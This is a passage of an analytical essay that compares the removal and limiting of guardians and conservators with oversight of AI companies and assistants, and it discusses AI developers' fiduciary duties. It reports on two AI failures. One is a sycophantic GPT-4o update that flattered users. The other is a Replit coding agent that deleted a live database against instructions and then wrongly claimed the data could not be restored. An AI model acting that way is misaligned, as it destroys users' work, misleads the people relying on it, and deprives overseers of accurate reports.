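A fiduciary whose licence is listed as "revoked, stayed, probation" in the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau's *Bureau Actions* may keep working if he obeys certain conditions. Even a real revocation leaves every court appointment in place until a judge ends it or the fiduciary resigns. Donna Bogdanovich therefore kept control of one client's money for nearly ten months after her arrest.

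Iris Hecker gave up her licence under a settlement that required her to resign from her positions and confirm this to the bureau. The records are confidential, so it is unclear whether she did. In March 2026 she signed the sale of a dead client's San Francisco home for $2.25 million. "I'm not practicing, I'm just finishing," she told CalMatters. State law allows unlicensed people to do such work in a few circumstances, but the public has no way to check whether any of them applied to her.

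A criminal court can move much faster. On 15 June 2026, a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge barred a fiduciary from practising while he awaited trial (*Order Prohibiting Practice as a Professional Fiduciary*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office had announced an arrest six days earlier without naming the suspect. *LA Man with Power of Attorney Accused of Stealing $6M from Clients* (2026), a local news report, identified him as Oveross. The order, which is unrelated to Bogdanovich, carries Oveross's name and case number.

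A court had also suspended Bogdanovich's licence within weeks of her arrest. The order against Oveross went further by requiring him, within seven days, to notify every court in which he had a pending case and give the bureau a complete list of the people and estates he was handling. A judge who receives that notice can appoint someone else, but would have no reason to do so without knowing of the suspension.

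Even so, the order relies on Oveross to report his own cases, and prosecutors accuse him of filing false accounts. The bureau should already have had the list from his annual statements. It would be safer for the bureau to search court records itself and send the notices directly.

The order came soon after the arrest, but more than two years after two people complained to the bureau in 2023. The bureau's investigator soon passed the matter to the state's justice department, and Oveross kept a valid licence while criminal investigators worked. They may have had good reason to avoid alerting him, and a complaint is not proof. But his other clients had no warning, and a court could have protected them by requiring two signatures on large payments until the investigation was over.

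### What makes removal usable?

A judge who can only dismiss a guardian or leave him alone will often leave him alone. An account freeze gives the judge a less expensive option. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guardian, Paul, is stealing from his ward, Ruth, and that if he is, he will take $9,000 in the six months before a full hearing. Acting at once would then save $900 on average. A freeze that lets the bank keep paying Ruth's regular bills might cost $500 to arrange, so it would be worth it. Replacing Paul immediately might cost $6,000 in fees and upheaval, which would make sense only if the chance that he was stealing were above two-thirds.

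Intervening requires less evidence when the harm would be irreversible. Suspending Steven Stryker's do-not-resuscitate order would have been justified on much weaker evidence than a judge would need to dismiss his guardian.

A Florida judge sought to remove Rebecca Fierle from 98 cases, and few counties have enough spare guardians to take over that many in a week. The model act lets a court name a successor in advance, and the guardian's annual report must state whether that person is still alive and able to serve. A successor normally gets all the old guardian's powers, but the judge can grant fewer.

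A new conservator needs the old one's records to know which bills are due and what happened to the money, but a conservator who has just been dismissed has the most reason to withhold them. Leyla Zabih's settlement with her ward's family required a final account, but she filed it two years after she resigned, once the court had ordered her to explain the delay. The ward, Nancy Encarnacion, had died about a month after the resignation.

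Courts can reduce this problem by collecting records throughout the guardianship. The Minnesota Legislature's *Reports; Appointment of Visitor; Monitoring; Court Orders* (2014), since amended, required conservators to file an account every year as well as on removal. If a conservator was 60 days late with an annual account, the judge had to order him to explain himself. A successor who also has access to the bank's records can begin without the old conservator's cooperation.

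Ruth's bond is $124,800. If Paul steals $18,000 a year, the bond will cover almost seven years of theft. A court that discovers him in the tenth year will find $180,000 missing, $55,200 of it uninsured. A bond and a prompt audit together therefore protect a ward better than either does alone. In Minnesota's worst audited cases, about half of the repayments came from bonds.

Removing a guardian can also harm the ward. Her new guardian may not know that she is frightened of hospitals or that her neighbour brings lunch on Thursdays. He may prefer a different care home, and he will charge for the hours he spends learning about her. The court should give weight to her wishes. If she likes a careless guardian, the court may serve her better by correcting his bookkeeping than by replacing him with a stranger.

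Some relatives also petition to remove a guardian to gain an advantage in a family quarrel. If Ruth's daughter asked the court to remove Paul, and the lawyers for Ruth and Paul each cost $15,000, Ruth might pay $30,000 from savings of $240,000 and end up with the same guardian. The model act lets a judge charge someone who petitions in bad faith for any court-ordered evaluation or visit. Kansas's committee would add the lawyers' fees, which are often larger. Courts should use that power sparingly, because a relative who was honestly mistaken will look much the same as a malicious one, and charging her may discourage others from raising concerns.

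### Who can remove the people in charge of an AI company?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had clear legal authority to do so, because a nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details.

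By Monday OpenAI's board had appointed two interim replacements for Altman, one after the other. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

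A law firm later reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

The directors may have been wrong about Altman, but they would have struggled to remove him even if they had been right. They had no successor the staff would accept, and they made no public case that might have changed employees' minds. A dismissed conservator cannot take the ward's house with him, but OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, who could quit. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, so their letter was not an impartial judgment of his conduct.

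OpenAI adopted a new structure in October 2025. Only the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. Those directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

When the structure began, Altman and all but one of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. This overlap weakens oversight, because a review adds little when the reviewers made the decision themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for the change and can go to court if the charity strays from its mission, so there is at least one outside check.

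Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, describes a different division of power, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. On almost every other matter, the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through one special share, held by a company of their own. Their control ends once that company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended.

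| Who holds power | Who can remove them at OpenAI | Who can remove them at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The company's directors | The company's directors |
| Most of the company's directors | The foundation | The trust, under Delaware's usual rule that whoever elects a director can remove her |
| The foundation's directors or the trustees | Their fellow directors, who also choose successors | The trustees chose their own successors under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023 |

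Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from its managers than OpenAI's foundation directors were at the start. But if directors elected by the trust removed the current chief executive, Dario Amodei, they would be dismissing a founder, and the founders would still control most shareholder votes. The staff could also side with him, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. The trust has never tried to have a chief executive removed, so nobody knows how it would fare.

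People affected by these companies' AI have no vote in either structure. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the company's public purpose.

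On paper, a ward has more power to seek an overseer's removal than an AI user does. Ruth can write to a judge and may get a hearing on whether Paul should keep his post. A man whose AI assistant has mismanaged his bills can sue for his losses or complain to a regulator, but he cannot ask anyone to review whether the person responsible should stay in charge. Giving every user a vote would not obviously help, since a company with hundreds of millions of users could probably sway or outlast them. A more practical step would be to let a regulator or an ombudsman require the trust or the foundation to hold a recorded vote on whether to keep a director after serious, repeated harm.

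### Can people be protected without removing anyone?

The quickest remedy is often to undo what the controller did. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. It could do so quickly because it had kept the previous version, which was ready to take over.

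Reversing a change does not undo the harm it has already done. Suppose a state agency's software has cut home-care hours for 2,000 people, and 500 of the cuts were wrong. Restoring the old rules gives all 2,000 their hours back. If each cut was ten hours a week at $35 an hour, restoring hours to the 1,500 people whose cuts were correct costs the agency $525,000 a week. That may be acceptable for two weeks while staff recheck the cases, but it gives them a strong reason to work quickly. The agency also owes the other 500 people something for the weeks they went without those hours. It could set aside money for this before switching the software on, as a conservator buys a bond before taking office.

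Withdrawing a model is closer to ending a guardianship, and it can be just as disruptive. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and others had become attached to it, and so many objected that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission should require a transition plan with any such order, unless the danger is immediate.

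A customer can also dismiss an AI provider by moving to another. Article 20 of the EU's GDPR helps by letting people get the personal data they gave a company in a machine-readable format and transfer it to a competitor. The right applies when the company processes the data based on their consent or a contract with them. It generally does not cover data the company inferred about them.

An assistant that has helped a father with dementia for two years may have inferred that he forgets his evening pills when his daughter is away and that he wants to hear bad news in the morning. These inferences may be the valuable part of its records, because if he can no longer explain such things, a new assistant will have to learn them by making mistakes. A provider could be required to hand over a plain list of his contacts, regular payments, medicines, preferences and past decisions, which the family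 could check for errors. The old assistant must also lose access to his bank account on the day he switches, so that he doesn't have two overseers at once.

Moving works only for people who have somewhere else to go. The disabled man whose hours the state agency sets cannot take his records to a rival agency, so he needs someone with the power to reverse the agency's decision.

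## Would narrower powers work better than closer monitoring?

By the time a court removes a guardian, the ward has usually lost something. Some of those losses could not have happened if the court had given the guardian less power at the start. Some reformers would keep guardians' powers broad and monitor guardians more closely. Others would grant only the powers that a ward needs someone else to hold, and only for a limited time. A third group would abolish guardianship and help people make their own decisions.

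### The arguments for each approach

Cate Boyko, who managed Minnesota's conservator auditors, has worked on better monitoring. In 2018 the Senate Special Committee on Aging called for stronger oversight and for courts to use alternatives to guardianship more often. The best reason to keep powers broad is that dementia gets worse. A judge who lets Paul Dahl pay his mother Ruth's bills but not choose her care home may have to hold another hearing within a year. Ruth would pay for the hearing, and she might have to stay in hospital until it ended.

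The Prindle Institute's *Conservatorships and the Problem of Possessing People* draws on Kant to defend a conservator's power on moral grounds. Parents control a child's money but may spend it only for the child's good, and the essay treats a conservator's power over someone with Alzheimer's disease the same way. If that is right, an honest conservator does no wrong by deciding for a person who cannot, and the monitor's job is to catch the dishonest ones. But the essay also says parents should hand over control gradually as a child matures. By the same reasoning, a conservator should take over gradually as an adult declines, which supports narrower orders.

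In *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, Kohn and English (2022) argue for both. English chaired the committee that drafted the 2017 model act, and Kohn was its reporter. They say an overly broad guardianship takes away rights a person could still use and may expose her to exploitation.

A limit can also work when nobody detects the abuse. When auditors check only one account in four, deterring a $40,000 theft takes a $160,000 penalty. If the bank will not release more than $5,000 without a court order, the most a conservator can take at once is $5,000, so a $20,000 penalty is enough.

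The call for abolition rests on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN committee that monitors the convention, rejects any system that removes a person's legal capacity, "even if this is in respect of a single decision". It also rejects systems in which someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, or in which decisions follow other people's idea of the person's best interests. Under the wording as corrected in 2018, any one of these features is enough for a system to be rejected, so even the narrowest limited guardianship is ruled out.

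The committee has not softened its position. In 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025), which compiles the committee's findings on each country. The United States has signed the convention but has not ratified it.

The committee's objection applies even to honest guardians, so better monitoring does not answer it. The law professor Robert Dinerstein, whom the Prindle Institute quotes, says guardianship evokes "a kind of 'civil death'" even when it works as intended. Philosophers who define freedom as not living at another person's mercy would probably agree.

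### How a limited order works

A limited guardianship gives the guardian only some of the powers state law allows. Lanier (2019), in *Understanding the Gap Between Law and Practice*, describes an imaginary woman who might need one. Norma is 78 and lives alone. She forgets her blood pressure pills, eats salty fried food against her doctor's advice, and has let bills pile up until the telephone company cut her off. Her niece wants to help, but Norma wants her to stay out of it. A young man Norma met at a diner has offered to pay her bills.

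A judge could appoint a conservator only to pay Norma's utilities and property tax from one account holding $1,200 a month. Norma would keep control of her home, her visitors, her diet and the rest of her money. The judge could end the order after a year unless someone proved she still needed it.

Norma might not need a conservator. The 2017 model act also allows "protective arrangements", in which a court deals with a particular problem without appointing anyone to take charge of the person. The judge could order automatic payment of her bills and, if the evidence showed that the young man was a serious financial danger, restrict his access to her.

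These limits depend on the people who deal with the conservator checking them. If Norma's bank accepts a certificate of authority without reading the restrictions on it, the conservator can empty her other accounts. A separate account with only $1,200 in it is safer because no clerk has to read the order.

Narrowing a guardian's powers also does little to prevent neglect. A guardian who never visits is using his powers too little, and removing some of them will not make him visit. Norma's conservator could still forget the electricity bill, so somebody has to check that he pays it.

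### How supported decision-making works

In a supported decision-making agreement, a person names someone to help her and lists the matters she wants help with. The supporter may gather information, explain the choices and tell a doctor or landlord what she has decided, but may not decide for her. In Texas, she can end the agreement at any time. Texas and Delaware were early to write such agreements into law, and both provide a standard form.

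The best-known American case involves Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* calls her the face of the latest wave of reform. She wanted to live with two friends who employed her in their shop. Her mother and stepfather sought a guardianship that would have let them decide where she lived, and temporary guardians had already placed her in a group home. In August 2013, when she was 29, a judge instead made the friends her limited guardians for one year and told them to help her make her own decisions. After that, she was to have their support without a guardian.

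Hatch's case combined the two approaches, using a one-year limited order as a transition to supported decision-making. Under the UN committee's definition, even that year counts as substitute decision-making. Hatch also already had friends nearby who were willing to help her, and many wards do not.

### How often do courts grant limited orders?

American legislators have favoured limited guardianship for decades. Kohn and English trace the idea to campaigns in the 1960s and 1970s against locking up people with mental illness when something less drastic would do. Idaho seems to have passed the first statute in 1976, and by 1987 more than forty states had one. The Associated Press's 1987 series led to a national conference in 1988 that recommended more limited orders.

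Judges still mostly grant full guardianships. Lanier cites a 2007 national study of public guardianship, led by Pamela Teaster, in which courts granted limited orders in fewer than 10% of cases. Public guardians often serve people who are severely impaired and have no family, so limited orders may be more common among other wards. Nobody has a reliable national figure, but Kohn and English conclude that the vast majority of guardianships are full.

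Time limits can be just as unpopular with applicants. In Scotland, *Medical certification of incapacity in guardianship applications* examined a random sample of 183 successful applications out of 1,821. In 45% of the sample, the applicant had asked for a guardianship with no end date.

A full guardianship order is easier than a limited one for nearly everyone except the ward. The petitioner avoids a second trip to court, and the judge doesn't have to work out which powers the ward should keep. According to Lanier, 37% of states either express a preference for limited orders or require petitioners to explain why a limited order wouldn't be enough, but courts may lack the staff to check the explanation.

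Families may also hear about full guardianship long before they see a judge. Disability Scoop's *Guardianship Often Recommended Over Alternatives* reports an online survey of more than 1,000 parents and over 150 disabled people about the move from school to adult life. School officials who gave them information on the options recommended full guardianship in 84% of cases and suggested supported decision-making in 16%.

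Kohn and English conclude that a stated preference is not enough and that the law must make full orders harder to get. The model act does this by requiring both the petitioner and the judge to justify full powers. That may help, though a judge in a hurry can copy the same explanation into every order. Ruth Dahl's judge followed these rules and still gave Paul full powers.

Practical help can remove the need for a guardianship order. Common Ground's *Bay County reduces adult guardianships by 45%* describes a Michigan county that tries to divert people to services such as home-delivered meals, help with chores and money management. Norma already gets a delivered lunch, and help with her bills and pills might be all she needs. The 45% fall is impressive, but the figure would be the same if some of the people diverted had gone without help, so the county should find out how they are doing a year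 later.

### What have evaluations of support measured?

There is little direct evidence. The Human Services Research Institute evaluated a Massachusetts pilot with nine adults who had intellectual or developmental disabilities. The participants reported more confidence and control, and the evaluators found no abuse or exploitation by supporters. These results are encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group, and nine people are too few to show that the arrangement is safe. Even if one in four supporters exploited the person they were helping, a group of nine would contain no victims about 7.5% of the time.

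Larger trials have tested a related idea for people with serious mental illness, who can often say while they are well what they want to happen in a crisis. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 394 people to usual care or to an offer of help in writing down those wishes from a peer worker, someone who had been through mental illness. Within a year, 27% of those offered help had been hospitalized against their will, compared with 40% of the others.

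In a less successful English trial, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) gave some of the 569 participants a plan agreed in advance with their clinicians. About 18% of those with a plan were compulsorily hospitalized, compared with 20% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had trouble getting clinicians to take the plans seriously, which may partly explain why the two trials had different results.

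Both trials measured whether help with planning prevents compulsory treatment. They did not test whether a supporter can replace a guardian for someone with advanced dementia, the case where the argument for abolition is weakest.

### Who might go without help?

Some people cannot communicate any preference, even with skilled help. For them, the UN committee would replace "best interests" with the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. This standard is better because it directs attention to what the person valued, but someone still has to interpret those preferences and sign the consent form. Washington State already tells guardians to start with the decision the ward would have made, so in these cases a good guardian may do almost the same job as the supporter the committee proposes. Peru, which ended guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, lets a judge appoint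 a supporter for a person who cannot express her will.

Others have nobody to support them. Between 70,000 and 330,000 older Americans cannot make their own medical decisions and have neither an advance directive nor anyone to decide for them, according to I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025). The UN committee says governments must provide support to isolated people. But a paid supporter with forty clients could know them as little as a professional guardian with forty wards knows theirs.

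In a University of Michigan study published in November 2026, Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues reviewed the records of 236 patients over 60 whom the university's hospital had referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024. The university's summary, Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (2026), describes these patients as highly vulnerable, especially those who got professional guardians. Kornicki's *The Hospital Pipeline* (2026) gives more detail, but she campaigns against guardianship, so her figures deserve more trust than her conclusions.

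Of the 211 patients who lived long enough to get a guardian, just over half got someone they knew and the rest got a professional. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Patients with no more than a high school education were more likely to be under full guardianship. Michigan law reserves full guardianship for someone "totally without capacity" to care for himself, and schooling seems irrelevant to that test. Less educated patients may have been sicker when they arrived, or judges and doctors may have underestimated them.

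Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, and only 20% went back. Kornicki blames guardianship, and professional guardians in particular. But she also reports that 80% of those with professional guardians went somewhere other than home, so if both figures are right, they went home about as often as the other patients. The hospital had kept patients for a month on average before it filed a petition, so many were probably too ill to live alone, whoever made the decision.

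The study supports a simpler reform for some of these patients, which is to let a spouse or other close relative automatically make medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Michigan has no law that does this, even for a spouse or adult child. More than 100 of the 211 patients had a relative, friend or neighbour willing to serve, and such a law could have spared many of them a guardianship, at least for medical treatment. It would have done little for the patients who had nobody.

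Supporters can exploit people too. Norma's young man from the diner could become her official supporter, explain each bill to her and steer the payments to himself. She would have made every decision, so there would be no conservator's account to audit. He would also have less power than a conservator, since she could refuse to sign a cheque or end the agreement. Which arrangement is safer for her depends on whether she would notice what he was doing. *Who Gets Comfort* (Kornicki, 2026) reports that 106 of the Michigan patients had been referred to adult protective services before or during their hospital stay. The researchers did not record why, but for patients like these a court should find out who the proposed supporter is before relying on him.

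### When help comes too seldom

In California, some families complain that the state takes control of people too rarely. Its mental-health conservatorship, which is separate from the kind Britney Spears was under, lasts one year at a time and applies to people who are "gravely disabled". The term used to cover people who could not provide their own food, clothing or shelter because of mental illness or chronic alcoholism. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 43, added people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, and people disabled by severe drug addiction alone.

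Families hoped California's new conservatorship law would get their relatives into treatment, while disability rights advocates feared it would force drugs on large numbers of people, according to KQED's *Few Get Long-Term Help Under New State Conservatorship Law* (2026). Neither has happened so far. Focal News' *California's Expanded Conservatorship Law Yields Modest Gains, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the number of people under these conservatorships rose by 4% across 19 large counties. Only six people were under one because of drug addiction alone.

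In February 2026, police in Walnut Creek shot and killed Joaquin Anthony Pereyra during a mental health crisis. His mother had spent months asking Contra Costa County to get him back on an antipsychotic drug that had worked before. *California Mental Health Reform* (Song, 2026) reports that she believes he would be alive if the county had used the new law. Nobody can know that, but her complaint is a fair objection to counting only the harm that guardians do.

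The small increase has several possible explanations. Many counties adopted the new definition only in January 2026, and some say they expanded voluntary treatment at the same time. The process also begins with a 72-hour hold. Los Angeles County ordered more than 500 of these for severe addiction in six months, but people often recover enough once the drugs wear off that they don't qualify for anything longer.

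A test based on what a person can do today works well if his condition is stable, but badly if he is capable on Thursday and in danger again by Sunday. A longer order might protect him, but the evidence for forced addiction treatment is weak. Michelle Cabrera, head of the association of county behavioural health directors, points to research suggesting that forced treatment can lower a person's tolerance for a drug and raise the risk of an overdose afterwards. Instructions that such a person wrote while well may be a better basis for acting than a new assessment every few days or a year without rights.

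### Giving an AI less authority

Like Norma's judge, a daughter who sets up an AI assistant for her father can grant general authority to run his affairs or permission only for particular tasks.

| Limit | How it might work for the father | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Named tasks | The assistant may pay three utility bills, up to $300 each | It cannot pay a plumber when a pipe bursts |
| Expiry date | The permission ends after six months unless someone renews it | Bills go unpaid if everyone forgets |
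| Confirmation | The assistant must ask before it closes an account or pays someone new | Delay, and requests that people approve without reading |
| Advice only | The assistant compares two insurance offers and he picks one | He may not follow the comparison, and it could be slanted |

Of these options, letting the AI advise but not act is the closest to supported decision-making, and it has the same weakness, which is that the adviser can sway the decision. Some participants in the Singapore study gave up their first choice after seeing the AI's advice. An assistant that cannot spend money could likewise persuade the father to buy the policy that pays its maker a commission.

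Requests for confirmation have to be rare to be useful. If the assistant takes 60 actions a week and each request takes 30 seconds to read, the daughter would need half an hour a week to read them all. She would probably start tapping "yes" without reading most of them, and if she read only one in five, she would miss 80% of the bad ones. If the assistant asked about only the three actions that week that were hard to undo, she could read them all in 90 seconds. But it is hard to decide which three those are, because turning away a telephone call can look harmless even when the caller is the nurse with a test result.

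The state agency that sets home-care hours could let its software increase a person's hours by itself but only recommend cuts. If the software proposed 2,000 cuts and an official spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take 667 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost about $33,000. Ten officials could finish in two weeks. The delay would cost more. If 1,500 of the cuts are correct and each saves $350 a week, waiting two weeks costs the agency $1.05 million. If the officials catch 400 of the 500 wrong cuts, they preserve $140,000 worth of care a week. The review therefore pays for itself if those errors would otherwise have lasted about eight weeks, even without counting injuries from lost care, such as falls in the bath.

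A written instruction is a weak limit. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one could not change the other. Like Norma's $1,200 account, this separation doesn't depend on anybody following an order.

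Even a well-built limit can weaken over time, because each extension makes sense at the time. After the burst pipe, the daughter raises the assistant's spending cap and lets it pay new people. Then she lets it read her father's email to find invoices, and later reset his passwords because he keeps forgetting them. Each change saves her an hour a month, but together they let anyone who takes control of the assistant get into his bank account and send the money to a stranger.

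She probably won't foresee this if she judges each permission separately. Ten permissions can combine in 45 pairs, and adding the tenth creates nine of them. Months without trouble will also reassure her, though a good record with three utility bills is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave with a whole bank account. The company may also encourage her to grant more permissions, since an assistant that does more is easier to sell and one that keeps asking seems slow compared with its rivals.

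Kohn and English propose making broad guardianship orders harder to get than narrow ones, and the same remedy would suit software. A company could start every assistant with few permissions and make "always allow" take more steps than "allow once". When a permission expired, the company could show the daughter the full list of permissions and ask which she still wanted. Android already withdraws some permissions from apps that people have not opened for months. The father's assistant would need exceptions, because he should not lose his heating when his daughter forgets to renew a permission. It could keep paying his existing utility bills and stop everything else until she replied.

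## Does the comparison hold for powerful AI?

A daughter can limit what her father's AI assistant may do, but the company that built it can still change the software overnight. A conservator with that much control over the father's affairs would owe him a fiduciary duty, but the company generally does not. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that a chatbot currently has no such duty to its users, so it could put an advertiser's interests ahead of theirs without telling them. He would place the duty on the companies that design and run these systems, not on the software.

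### Why might a developer owe its users loyalty?

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues for such a duty in detail. He starts with people who use an assistant for months. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it steps in, and can change any of this. Users cannot inspect the training or the tests, so they cannot tell whether a change serves their interests. They also come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it and adapt it to their habits.

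Lange also requires an undertaking, meaning that the fiduciary has promised, openly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, and that person has reasonably relied on the promise. Without this condition, an employer would count as his employees' fiduciary, since he too has wide discretion over people who depend on him. A conservator makes the promise when he accepts his appointment. On this view, a developer makes it by designing a product that seems attentive and concerned for the user, whatever the terms of service say.

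This step is the most open to doubt. A shop clerk who remembers a customer's name has not agreed to put the customer's interests before the shop's. Lange can reply that the customer has not spent months confiding in the clerk. His argument is more convincing when an AI assistant advises people on serious matters or acts for them. An AI assistant that pays a man's bills is doing part of a conservator's job, even if its manner is cold.

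Once the duty exists, it has four parts. The table lists the main measures Lange derives from each part, with a corresponding breach by Paul Dahl, the fictional conservator.

| Duty | What a developer should do | How Paul could break the same duty |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and let outsiders review the training | Hire his own company to care for Ruth |
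| Care | Watch users as a group for harm that builds up slowly, and act on it | Never visit, and so never learn that she has stopped eating |
| Candour | Promise only what the company will keep up, and give notice of important changes, with reasons and time to leave | Move her savings without telling her or the court |
| Good faith | Review major changes against what users signed up for, and keep the reasons on file | Invest her money to suit his politics |

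A breach of loyalty does not require harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under that conflict. A developer has such a conflict when it earns more if people use its assistant for longer and lets that interest shape the assistant.

Lange takes his rule for such conflicts from fiduciary law. The developer must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting decisions, and if that fails too, it must stop the activity. Suppose a developer earns commission from some of the sellers its shopping assistant recommends. It could refuse the commission. Failing that, it could keep commission rates away from the staff and data that shape the recommendations. If the assistant still favoured the paying sellers, the developer would have to stop recommending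 their products.

Neutralising a conflict of interest may be harder for AI than for a financial adviser, whose commission is at least separate from her advice. Developers of commercial assistants may train them on the same signals that measure engagement, and Lange says current methods struggle to separate the two. The rule would also have been stricter than the Ventura County court was with Angelique Friend. The judge accepted her use of her husband's company because it charged the market rate, but Friend could have removed the conflict by hiring another agency, if one was available.

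The company's duty of care includes a duty to find out whether users are being harmed. Someone who becomes delusional over several weeks sees one conversation at a time, while the company can see them all. If it could detect such a pattern and does not look, it breaches its duty even if it could not have prevented the harm. It may choose a design that protects privacy, but not one meant to keep it ignorant. Lange admits that this monitoring also gives the company more power over its users.

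In discussing the duty of candour, he cites the companion app Replika. After an undisclosed update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold. The posts do not establish clinical diagnoses, but the rise suggests that the change mattered a great deal to some users.

A developer's position differs most from a guardian's when both act in good faith. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant disagree with people more often because it thinks this is good for them. The company expects to lose business and announces the change in advance. He still calls this a breach, because users did not sign up for the company's idea of their good. A guardian sometimes has to override a ward for her own good, but the developer of an ordinary assistant has no authority to do that to users.

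His duties can conflict here. He treats training an assistant to flatter people to increase engagement as disloyal, yet a company that removes the flattery from users who enjoy it may be imposing its own view of their welfare. He would require stronger reasons for the change and, where possible, a choice of settings. This seems workable for an assistant's tone, but much less so when the assistant has been reinforcing a user's delusions.

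### Would a fiduciary duty change what companies do?

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) were answering an earlier and broader proposal by the law professor Jack Balkin, who had argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen object in *Symposium*, a summary of their draft, that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that shareholders' interests would keep prevailing unless a reform left directors no legal choice. He quoted a Delaware court's statement that directors must, within their legal discretion, "treat stockholder welfare as the only end".

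Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that legal discretion does not include breaking the law. If a statute gave the company a duty to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that duty would be liable even if profits rose. He adds that financial firms have long worked under similar duties, and that a strong temptation to act selfishly is a reason to impose a fiduciary duty rather than an obstacle to one.

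Tuch seems right about a clear duty, such as a ban on secret commissions. Pozen's point holds up better when the duty is as vague as "act in users' interests", because directors then have to decide what it means and can interpret it in shareholders' favour. Directors of public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to favour users, but are not obliged to.

Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors is poor. A patient has to describe her symptoms to get treatment, whereas Facebook collects far more personal data than a communications network needs. This objection has less force against AI assistants, since an assistant that pays bills has to know what its user owes. Their doubts about consent apply to assistants too. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it classified their interests, and users of an assistant may be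 just as unaware of who pays for its recommendations.

More broadly, they fear that a mild duty would replace stronger reforms. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain had proposed a bargain that would exempt companies from many state privacy laws if they accepted the duty. Pozen preferred measures such as taxing data collection and limiting the lines of business a platform may enter. He told Fitch that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the fiduciary idea "alone should give pause" to anyone who wanted to keep the option of breaking up Facebook.

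Lange answers that his proposal is narrower, covering assistants that people use over long periods, not platforms in general. He asks for changes inside companies, not lawsuits by individuals, and wants them to add to regulation and competition policy. This deals with much of the complaint about doctors, but it does not remove the conflict with profit, which he accepts is built into how companies develop assistants today. He also warns that a company might adopt a few of his measures, claim to comply and leave the conflict in place.

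Guardianship cases lend some support to that warning. The Kansas social worker who abused people in his group home owed a fiduciary duty as a guardian, and so did the conservators who stole from their wards. The duty gave judges a reason to act once they knew of a breach, but it offered little protection when nobody checked for one.

### What difference does it make that users can leave?

Ruth cannot dismiss Paul, her guardian, without a judge's approval, but most people who use an AI assistant are competent adults who can close their accounts at any time. This is a good argument for supervising developers less closely than guardians. A competent user does not need a hearing before signing up or a court visitor afterwards.

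However, leaving protects her only from harm that she notices and that costs more than moving. Suppose the shopping assistant's steering costs each user $30 a year. If switching to a rival takes three hours and she values an hour at $20, leaving costs her $60, which takes two years to recover. Even if she knew about the steering, she might sensibly stay, and so might millions of others who were free to go, especially since the rival may take commissions too.

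Some people cannot leave, such as the disabled man whose home-care hours are set by a state agency. Others, such as a father with dementia, may not know that they could switch. Lange limits his argument to people who use an assistant voluntarily and leaves other settings open. His argument therefore offers the least help to people whose position is closest to a ward's, and they have the strongest claim to checks like those a court is supposed to provide.

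### How can one controller be loyal to millions?

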